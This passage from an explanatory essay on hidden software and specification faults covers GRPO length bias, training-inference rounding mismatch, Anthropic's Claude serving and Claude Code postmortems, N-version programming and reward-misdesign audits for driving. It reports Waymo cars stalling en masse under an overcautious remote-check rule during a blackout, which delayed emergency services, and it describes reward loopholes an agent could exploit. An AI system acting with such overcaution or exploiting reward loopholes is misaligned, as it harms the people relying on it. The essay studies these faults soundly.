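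Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) traced the fault in the company's library to a default loss function. The function correctly returned the mean loss for the texts it received, but it had no information about the rest of the batch. The training program relied on it anyway, as did many others. The corrected function adds up the losses and divides by the number of tokens in the whole accumulated batch. Hugging Face shipped the change within a day of hearing from Unsloth.

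Unsloth found that splitting the batch into more pieces always gave a higher training loss, and offers a proof that it must. The proof assumes that every piece has the same total loss regardless of its length, so that shorter pieces have a higher loss per token, which is not always true. If the 100-token text had a mean loss of 1.0 and the 900-token text 2.0, the faulty average would still be 1.5, below the correct average of 1.9. Short texts probably tend to have a higher loss per token, because the model has less context for predicting each token, and this would explain what Unsloth observed.

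How much damage the bug did is less clear. Unsloth fine-tuned a model on batches of 16 texts, splitting each batch in different ways, and measured how far the resulting weights were from those of an unsplit run. The distance rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of pieces grew. Unsloth attributes 0.0068 to unavoidable rounding, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that its fix reduces the error more than tenfold. Neither company reported whether the affected models performed worse on any task.

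### Length and difficulty in GRPO

Gradient accumulation had a correct formula that the code failed to follow. With GRPO, the algorithm used to train the Boat Race agents described earlier, the published formula itself contains the skew. GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation. For each question, it samples a group of answers, scores them (1 for right and 0 for wrong, for example) and gives each answer an advantage:

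A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that dividing by length and dividing by the standard deviation each distort what the model learns.

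Suppose a group contains two right answers and two wrong ones, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A wrong answer of 100 tokens receives a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens receives 0.001. Training therefore favors longer answers when the model is wrong, because they reduce the penalty per token, and shorter answers when it is right, because they increase the reward per token. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias in a separate analysis. In its experiments, a simpler training method also produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers than from right ones alone.

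When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with GRPO, the answers grew steadily longer, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply and check its own work. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may account for part of the growth. They also found that DeepSeek's starting model already wrote self-correcting phrases before any reinforcement learning, and that more of these phrases did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

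To test the explanation, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school competition maths, once with GRPO and once with a version called Dr. GRPO, which omits both divisions. Answers grew longer at first under both methods. Under GRPO, answers kept growing even when the reward had almost stopped improving, but under Dr. GRPO they levelled off. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers without reducing accuracy. These results support their explanation of the excess length, but also show that the bias did not cause all of the growth, since answers grew at first without it.

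Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question influences training. If one answer in eight is right, the advantages before the division are 0.875 for the right answer and −0.125 for each wrong one, with an average size of 0.22. In an evenly split group, the average size is 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviations, 0.33 and 0.5, raises these averages to 0.66 and 1, so the lopsided question's influence rises from 44% of the even one's to 66%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes very easy and very hard questions as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones. In this example, the single right answer does get a larger advantage, 2.65 compared with 1, but the lopsided group's average is still smaller.

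Under the definitions used here, GRPO's biases are misspecification, because code that divides by the length follows the published formula. Liu and colleagues also found a coding error of the same kind in PPO, an older algorithm on which GRPO builds. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but all five open-source implementations they examined did. The error predates GRPO's publication. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from an earlier stage of training, in which software packs text into blocks of fixed length. It was harmless there because dividing by a constant only rescales the loss. If they are right, the reused code, like Ariane 5's conversion, depended on a condition that its new setting didn't meet, in this case a fixed length.

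### One model in two programs

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses one fast program to generate answers and another, with the same parameters, to compute updates. The two programs define the same model mathematically, but they do the arithmetic in different orders and so round differently. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that these rounding differences can make training collapse.

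The usual update rule assumes that the answers came from the policy it is updating. If π(y) is the probability of answer y in the training program and μ(y) its probability in the generating program, an exact correction would multiply each answer's contribution by

π(y) / μ(y)

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for all the tokens, so small differences can compound. If every token were 0.1% more probable in one program than in the other, a 1,000-token answer would be 2.7 times as probable, and an 8,000-token answer about 3,000 times as probable. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch still grew with answer length.

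Most developers use BF16, a 16-bit number format that covers a huge range but spaces its values widely. The next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. FP16, an older 16-bit format, has a much narrower range but finer spacing, and its next number above 1 is about 1.001. Qi and colleagues switched both programs to FP16, which takes a few lines of code, and the mismatch over whole answers became roughly 24 times smaller.

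The main experiment used 1,460 maths problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model was capable of solving every problem, a sound training method should have brought its accuracy close to 100%. The pass mark was set at 95%.

| Method | Number format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the two divisions | BF16 | 73% or 84%, depending on the library | Collapsed |
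| The same, with a correction for each token | BF16 | 82% or 88% | Collapsed |
| The same, with a correction for each whole answer | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic method with the exact correction | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

On AIME 2024, a separate maths competition, the best BF16 method scored 34% and FP16 scored 39%. With FP16, the training algorithms performed almost identically, which suggests that much of the apparent difference between them under BF16 came from how well each tolerated the mismatch.

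The damage came from the mismatch between the two programs, not from the coarser numbers themselves. Before any further training, the same model scored 50.4% in BF16 and 50.6% in FP16 on one set of maths questions. In another test, BF16 training became stable when the generating program used 32-bit numbers, but generation then took almost three times as long.

Before a run collapsed, the two programs disagreed more and more, until for some tokens one gave a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. Engineers could monitor this gap as an early warning. Qi and colleagues don't recommend FP16 for everything, because its narrow range could cause overflows in very large models. Their main experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, although FP16 also helped in runs with 14 and 30 billion parameters.

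The fault is assuming that two implementations of the same formula are interchangeable. A reviewer would not call any line in either program wrong, because each program rounds within the normal limits of its format.

### Three bugs in serving Claude

A correctly trained model can still give bad answers if the software that runs it has a bug. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the software that served the models, whose parameters had not changed.

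The earliest bug, from 5 August, sent some ordinary short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic was preparing to handle up to a million tokens of text at a time. Those requests got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers misdirected many more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

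The share of users affected was much higher than the share of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even at a constant misrouting rate of 0.8%, a user who sent 45 independent requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouting. The requests were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a long series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

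The other two bugs affected how Claude chooses its next token. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software running it then discards the unlikely ones, to avoid nonsense, and draws one of the rest at random. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number, k, of the most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Claude uses, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. Both methods have to find the most probable tokens, and Anthropic's software used a top-k operation to do so.

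On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI. A change meant to speed up the calculation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code the models wrote had obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic has not published the share of requests affected.

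The third bug dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. The model should always choose that token at zero temperature. Anthropic added a workaround and later traced the problem to mixed number formats. The software calculated probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, moved some steps to 32-bit numbers to save time. As a result, the token ranked most probable could differ between steps.

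In a simplified example, one step finds that the highest token probability is 0.4004, and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability. BF16 can't represent 0.4004 exactly, so it stores the nearest value, about 0.40039. If the second step compares this stored value with the original 0.4004, the top token falls just below the threshold and the software discards it.

In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to fix this problem and removed the workaround, which it believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler's approximate top-k operation, which finds the most probable tokens quickly by accepting small errors among the least likely ones. With certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

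Suppose the model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, "a" 5%, "the" 3% and "located" 2%. If the operation loses "Paris", the software scales up the other three probabilities to total 100%, so "a" now has a 50% chance, "the" 30% and "located" 20%. The software can no longer choose the correct answer, even though the model calculated the original probabilities correctly.

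Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It does not report what share of requests this bug affected. The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after the top-k step and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic replaced the approximate top-k operation with an exact one, with little loss of speed.

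Anthropic's routine evaluations missed all three bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token later in the answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Since most answers were still good and the symptoms varied between models and platforms, the complaints looked like ordinary variation for several weeks. This is Anthropic's account, and outsiders can't check its figures for affected requests.

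### A coding agent that lost its reasoning

After users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic published a second postmortem in April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It again attributes the problems to three changes, but only one of them was a coding error. This time the fault was in the software around the model, which controls what text the model receives and how long it may reason.

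The coding error made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning. The agent normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation as it works through a task, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit. From 26 March, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, which would make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even the reasoning from the current step.

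Claude Code kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Uber's software lost track of Elaine Herzberg's movement in a similar way, by discarding earlier positions it still needed. The Claude Code bug also made the software reprocess text that it would otherwise have stored, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

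The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions run from the command line. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

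The other two changes did what Anthropic had intended. On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but Anthropic ran a broader set of tests after the complaints, and two models scored 3% lower on one of them. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

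These two changes count as misspecification if the standard is what users wanted from a coding agent. Outside observers could not have distinguished them from the coding error, because all three made the agent seem less capable. Each change also ran on its own schedule and affected a different share of usage, so the complaints again appeared to have no single cause.

### Which faults are common, and how much details matter

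Several research groups have classified faults in learning software. In 2019 Md Johirul Islam and colleagues examined 2,716 posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow and 500 bug fixes in projects that used five deep-learning libraries. Around two-thirds of the bugs caused a crash. The sample favours crashes, however, so this result doesn't show that learning code rarely fails quietly. Programmers notice a bug that stops a training run with an error message, but they may never suspect one that makes a model slightly worse.

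Florian Tambon and colleagues looked for silent bugs in Keras and TensorFlow, two widely used deep-learning libraries. In 1,168 closed reports, they found 77 reproducible silent bugs that affected users' programs, or 6.6% of the reports. This is a minimum because it includes only the silent bugs that somebody noticed, reported and described well enough for others to reproduce.

The broadest classification comes from Nargiz Humbatova and colleagues (2020), who analysed 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They sorted faults into five main groups, covering the model's structure, its inputs, the training process, the use of graphics processors and calls to library functions. The largest group, training, includes wrong loss functions and badly prepared data. The interviews revealed faults that did not appear in the public records. A follow-up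 survey of 21 other developers covered 15 fault categories. For each of 13 categories, at least half of the developers had experienced such faults.

Reinforcement learning introduces additional kinds of bugs because the program has to interact with an environment. Amin Nikanjam and colleagues analysed 761 posts and reports about reinforcement-learning programs and checked their classification of the faults with 19 developers. The faults they identified include leaving out exploration, so that the agent never tries unfamiliar actions, and failing to mark the end of an episode, so that the agent goes on counting rewards it can no longer collect. In both cases the program runs normally, but the agent learns worse.

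These classifications don't measure how much a fault changes the result, so researchers have to train agents repeatedly and compare them to find out. In 2018 Peter Henderson and colleagues found that different published implementations of the same algorithm could give very different scores. They also trained ten agents with identical code and settings but different random seeds, split them into two groups of five, and found that the groups' average results differed significantly. A team that compares a few runs before and after a code change could therefore easily miss a real bug or blame a harmless edit.

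Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) studied why PPO usually scores higher than TRPO, the algorithm it was designed to replace. PPO's inventors had attributed its success to a new way of limiting how far each update can change the policy. But PPO's standard code also contains small additions that its published description barely covers, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually reducing the step size. Engstrom's team switched these on and off separately and found that they accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. In 2022, Shengyi Huang and colleagues listed 37 implementation details needed to reproduce PPO's published results.

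If such details help make an algorithm work, a programmer who follows the published formula exactly may get a worse agent than one who copies the original code. A specification that omits them is incomplete, and a tester cannot use it to tell necessary details from accidental ones. Experiments by Qi and colleagues show that the problem persists with language models. The same algorithm with the same number format peaked at 73% in one library and 84% in the other, a gap they attribute to the different software the libraries use to spread the work across processors. They had to fix a bug in one library's version of Dr. GRPO before they could run the comparison.

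## Why faults stay hidden and then affect every copy

Anthropic's workaround for one sampling bug hid a second bug for months. Faults also go unnoticed because their triggers are rare, averages conceal them, or people blame the damage on something else. By the time someone finds a fault, the same program may be running on thousands of machines.

### Rare triggers

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a mistake in a program for a simplified anti-missile system. A function needed the x and y coordinates of three points, but the programmer passed it the first point's y-coordinate in place of the second's. The mistake made the program fail in only 1,297 of a million random tests, although it looks as if it would ruin almost every result.

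The program had earlier passed an acceptance check of 200 tests. At that failure rate, the chance of passing is

(1 − 0.001297)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.77

so such a check misses the fault about three times in four. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would need about 2,300 tests.

Each test represented an unusual radar event. If such an event happens every ten minutes, as Knight and Leveson suppose, this fault would make one installation fail about every five days. Across a thousand installations, it would cause a failure about every eight minutes. A condition that few tests reach can therefore occur often once a program is widely used.

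### Compensation

The integral term in a feedback controller can't correct a sensor offset, as in the case of the car that drove off-centre. It can correct an offset in the command, but the correction hides the fault.

Suppose a drone's controller can command up to 10 units of sideways thrust in either direction, and a wrong constant in the code subtracts 3 units from every command. In calm air the drone starts to drift, and the integral term grows until the controller commands 3 units. The sideways thrust is then zero, and the drone hovers where it should.

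| Condition | Thrust needed | Command needed | Thrust delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Moderate gust | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Strong gust | 8 | 11, above the limit of 10 | 7 |
| Strong gust from the other side | −8 | −5 | −8 |

The controller has 10 units of control authority but uses 3 of them to cancel the offset. A gust that takes 8 units to counter will push the drone away, because only 7 are left. Testing in an equally strong wind from the other side would not reveal the fault, because the offset then helps the controller. An engineer who checks only the drone's position will see no problem until the strong gust arrives. Checking the commands would reveal the fault much earlier, since they should average zero in calm air but average 3.

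Code can also hide a fault elsewhere in the same program. The anti-missile programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. Some programmers checked only whether the angle they formed was 0° and forgot that 180° also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson found that this mistake caused 231 failures in one program but only 37 in another, because the rest of each program worked differently. Rewriting the surrounding code in the second program could make it fail more often, even if the faulty line stayed the same.

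### Averages and wrong explanations

A fault that affects a small part of a system's work has little effect on its average performance. Suppose a car does 1% of its driving in heavy rain, and a fault triples its crash rate there. If the rate would otherwise be the same in all weather, the overall rate rises by only 2%:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. A car that runs 0.3 m wide on every bend is too far right on left-hand bends and too far left on right-hand ones. On a route with equal numbers of both, its average offset from the lane centre is zero.

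People also blame the wrong cause, often because the trigger is easier to see than the fault. They notice the gust that pushed the drone away but not the 3 missing units. They may also mistake the damage for ordinary variation, as happened with the early complaints about Claude.

A rare fault can make a wrong diagnosis look right. Suppose a coding error stops a warehouse robot at random, on average once every five weeks. A technician suspects a sensor, replaces it and watches the robot for a week. The chance of seeing no stop in that week is e^(−1/5), or about 82%, even though replacing the sensor did not fix the error.

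### Two channels, one program

The three braking computers in an earlier example failed together because they shared a bug. A calculation for two redundant flight computers shows how much protection such a bug removes. Suppose each computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hardware failure on any flight (these probabilities are invented). If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same flight is 0.001², or one in a million.

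Now suppose both computers run the same program, and some flight condition triggers a bug that stops them both on 1 flight in 10,000. With p for the hardware failure and c for the common one, the chance of losing both is

P = c + (1 − c)p² ≈ 0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.000101

This is about 100 times the earlier figure. The bug causes 9% of a single computer's failures but 99% of the pair's. A third identical computer would reduce the hardware term to 1 in a billion, but the total would still be about 1 in 10,000.

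Ariane 5 had this arrangement on its first flight, with one active inertial reference unit and an identical one on standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the oversized number shut down the standby unit first and the active one in the next 72-millisecond cycle, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

If two units each broke down at random once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance that the second would fail within 72 milliseconds of the first would be about two in a billion. Near-simultaneous failure of identical units is therefore strong evidence of a shared cause.

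The units shut down because their specification required it after any software exception, an error that interrupts normal processing. This rule makes sense if an exception means a broken part, since the other unit is probably healthy. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the rule to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". The engineers had in effect designed the system to treat a software error as a hardware failure, so it switched off two working computers. The board suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. It also wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

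The same reasoning applies to a fleet in which every vehicle runs the same program, an arrangement often called a software monoculture. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of getting stuck on a given day. If they get stuck independently, about 10 are stuck on a typical day, and rarely more than 20. If all 1,000 cars run one program that fails under some citywide condition on 1% of days, the average is still 10 a day, but all 1,000 get stuck on about four days a year and none do on the other days. A city that can tow 10 cars every day could not cope with 1,000 at once.

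### Separately written programs

One possible remedy is N-version programming, which Avižienis and colleagues recommend. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority result. The largest gains in reliability depend on the assumption that the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions of the anti-missile program, 9 from students at the University of Virginia and 18 from students at the University of California, Irvine. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Once a program had passed its 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its 241 results per case with those of a 28th, heavily tested program.

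The programs were individually reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of test cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. The shared faults they had analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so having the same teachers could not alone explain them.

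Avižienis and several of his former students objected that this was not proper N-version programming. They criticised the casual development process, the use of a class project, the small number of acceptance tests and the six-page specification, which they thought gave the programs little room to differ. In their later six-version experiment, programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

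In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They wrote that their specification was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmers, whereas the critics' longer one prescribed algorithms and so reduced diversity. They also thought that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because programs can fail on the same difficult input through quite different mistakes, and the voting system compares only their outputs.

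Knight and Leveson's best evidence is a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own. Its results also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines are a poor model of an aircraft manufacturer, and Knight and Leveson claimed their result only for the problem they had tested. But nobody had shown that professional methods would make failures independent.

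Voting still helped. A single version failed in 0.07% of cases on average, while a vote among three failed in about 0.004%, nearly 20 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed in about 0.0001%. Separate versions can therefore be worth having, but an engineer who multiplies their failure rates together will greatly overestimate the benefit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

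Cost has also limited the method, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again. But versions written by the same model may share more mistakes than those written by 27 students, because they all come from the same training.

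### A cautious rule in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

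Waymo's lawyers at first refused to disclose the number of stoppages, calling it a trade secret, but the company later reported 1,593 to California's regulator (World Journal, *停電應變失靈 Waymo認車隊停擺1600次*). Each lasted at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city (Axios, 2025, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*), so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the local transportation authority, says that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and an ambulance lost 40 minutes.

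The harm came from hundreds of cars waiting at the same time, so the rule would have looked tolerable if judged by an average. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every reported stoppage was an additional attempt to cross one, the cars got through without a long wait more than four times out of five. For a single car, an occasional delay at a dark junction is a reasonable result of caution.

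A simple model shows how the rule becomes a fault when there are enough cars. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 dispatchers were on duty at a time for Waymo's entire fleet. Suppose all 70 could take requests from San Francisco and each request took two minutes. Together they could answer 35 requests a minute. The other numbers in the model are invented.

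| Cars in service | Driving time between requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 minutes | 32 | 2 minutes |
| 500 | 20 minutes | 45 | 2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 20 minutes | 300 | 8.6 minutes |

In the last row, the cars send requests faster than the dispatchers can answer them, so the queue grows until only 700 cars are still moving. Those 700 make 35 requests a minute, which the dispatchers can just handle. Tripling the rate of requests increases the number of stopped cars more than ninefold. The same blackout would have caused little trouble with half as many cars, so a rule that passed testing in a small fleet could fail in a larger one without any change to the code. The problem would be worse in real traffic, because stopped cars get in the way of moving ones. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking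 others.

The event that stopped the cars also overloaded the people who could move them, so the emergency hotline meant to help with stuck cars failed at the same time. At a city hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers to first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency workers once waited 53 minutes.

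CBS News gave a different explanation from Waymo's, reporting that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Both problems may have contributed, but they need different repairs. Extra dispatchers would shorten a backlog but could not help a car without a connection. Outsiders can't easily determine the cause because Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car.

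Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service sooner. If Waymo's account is right, the code followed its rule, but the rule was misspecified because it depended on a remote worker being free, much as MCAS depended on a pilot reacting within seconds. A better rule would have accounted for the length of the queue and had the car treat the junction as a four-way stop, or pull over, when help was slow.

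### One correction for every copy

Shared software also makes faults easier to remove. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the city hearing that the company could now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark signals would not need to request help, as Wang reports. Nobody could retrain 1,000 human drivers so quickly. Waymo's November 2026 recalls covered its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers, but engineers had only one program to repair. With three independently written programs, they would have had to check each for the same mistake and might have needed three different repairs.

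An incomplete correction also reaches every car. In May 2026, after Waymo had added protections against flooded roads, several of its cars got stuck in a sudden storm in Atlanta. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes one that stopped in water three times on one trip and once drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo said the streets had flooded before the weather service issued a flash-flood advisory, one of the signals the company uses to prepare for bad weather. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in that city in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

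A regulator that loses confidence in shared software has reason to restrict every vehicle that runs it. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo to stop driving on all of the state's freeways after its cars had trouble at construction zones on Highway 101.

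## Checking the specification before the system is built on it

Engineers can find some faults in a specification before anyone trains a policy or writes a controller. They take situations where people already agree on the right behaviour and work out what the specification would reward or require.

### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight such checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The checks also work for the cost functions that planners use, because a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Failing any of the first four checks in the table shows a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

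| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The car earns reward for staying in the centre of its lane |
| Wrong order of preference | A trip that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | Driving scores higher than parking even if one trip in ten ends in a crash |
| Learnable loophole | The car can collect reward for progress again and again by driving in circles |
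| Missing attribute | Nothing in the reward reflects passenger comfort, so violent acceleration costs nothing |
| Redundant attributes | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count the same dent |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until one learning algorithm drives well in one simulator |
| Incomplete description | The published paper leaves out the time limit |

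Reward shaping means rewarding behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good results, in addition to the results themselves. One example is a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. A penalty for fuel use can also conflict with safety, since it discourages hard acceleration that might avoid a crash. But people care about fuel costs, so any trade between fuel and safety is worth making if the weights are right, whereas a trade between safety and lane changes may gain nothing that anyone wants.

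### Preference order and indifference points

People struggle to rate a car journey with a number, but they can often say which of two journeys is better. The preference check uses two journeys, one of which is obviously better. The designer calculates the return that the reward function gives each journey, and if the worse journey has the higher return, the reward function is wrong.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. One of their cases was the reward published in 2017 with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of added speed, and it subtracts up to 2 points for leaving the lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway, outside its lane, earns

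500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

while a parked car earns 0. By this calculation, wrecking the car costs as much as losing 0.02 mm of progress.

A reward function can pass this check and still tolerate far too much risk. To measure the tolerance, take a bad outcome A, a safe default B and a good outcome C. At some probability p, getting B for certain is worth exactly as much as a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise:

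G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

where G is the return. Solving for p gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

This is the indifference point. If the chance of success is higher than p, the reward function ranks the gamble above the safe default.

Knox and colleagues applied the formula to a 2018 reward function for crossing road intersections. The car received +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. They assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car that never moves waits until the 20-second time limit.

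| Outcome | Return |
|---|---|
| A: crash halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1 |
| B: stay put | 100 × (−0.01) = −1 |
| C: cross safely | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8 |

The indifference point is therefore 9.1/10.9, or 0.83. A policy that crashes in 16% of its attempts, or about once every 110 metres of driving, scores better than one that stays put.

The time limit also affects the result, although researchers often set one only to keep training short. In the 2018 paper, the limit was 60 seconds at intersections where the view was blocked. If a crossing still took 4 seconds, staying put would lose 3 points, and the indifference point would fall to 0.65. Under the same reward, driving would score better on average than staying put even if a third of attempts ended in a crash. This is one reason Knox and colleagues treat an incomplete description as a warning sign.

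### What the audit found

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. Thirteen clearly used reward shaping. The team studied ten of the 19 closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them, and could estimate returns for nine. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked, though one of these was for a racing game.

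The other two ranked the crash below staying parked, but they still ranked driving above parking when crashes were frequent. Even the strictest of the nine would do so for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the team estimated a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would.

These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they leave out the discounting that most of the papers used in training. More precise assumptions are unlikely to close a 2,000-fold gap. But the papers described research in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, so the audit doesn't show what rewards commercial developers used. All eight teams that explained their design process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error. This probably removed the most obvious loopholes, but it may also have fitted the rewards to a particular learning algorithm and simulator.

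One practical objection to realistic collision penalties is that they can prevent a car from learning to drive. If the designer of the intersection reward wanted no more than one crash per 100,000 km, at 20 metres per crossing, that would be one crash in 5 million attempts. The formula would then require a collision penalty of about 9 million points, compared with 1 point for getting across. An untrained car that crashed half the time would lose an average of 4.5 million points per attempt, but only 1 point by staying put, so the learning algorithm would settle on never moving.

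Knox and colleagues reply that this is a problem with the training method, not a reason to change the goal. A penalty small enough for a beginner is too small for a competent driver, so no fixed low value is right. They suggest starting either with a policy that already drives reasonably well or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the policy improves. The argument is sound in principle, but they had not tested it and listed an experiment as future work.

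The designer still has to decide what the true value is. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome, including collisions, delays and fuel use, in money. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, a trip worth $20 would justify a risk of death of at most about 1 in 580,000. This makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to justify the value placed on preventing a death.

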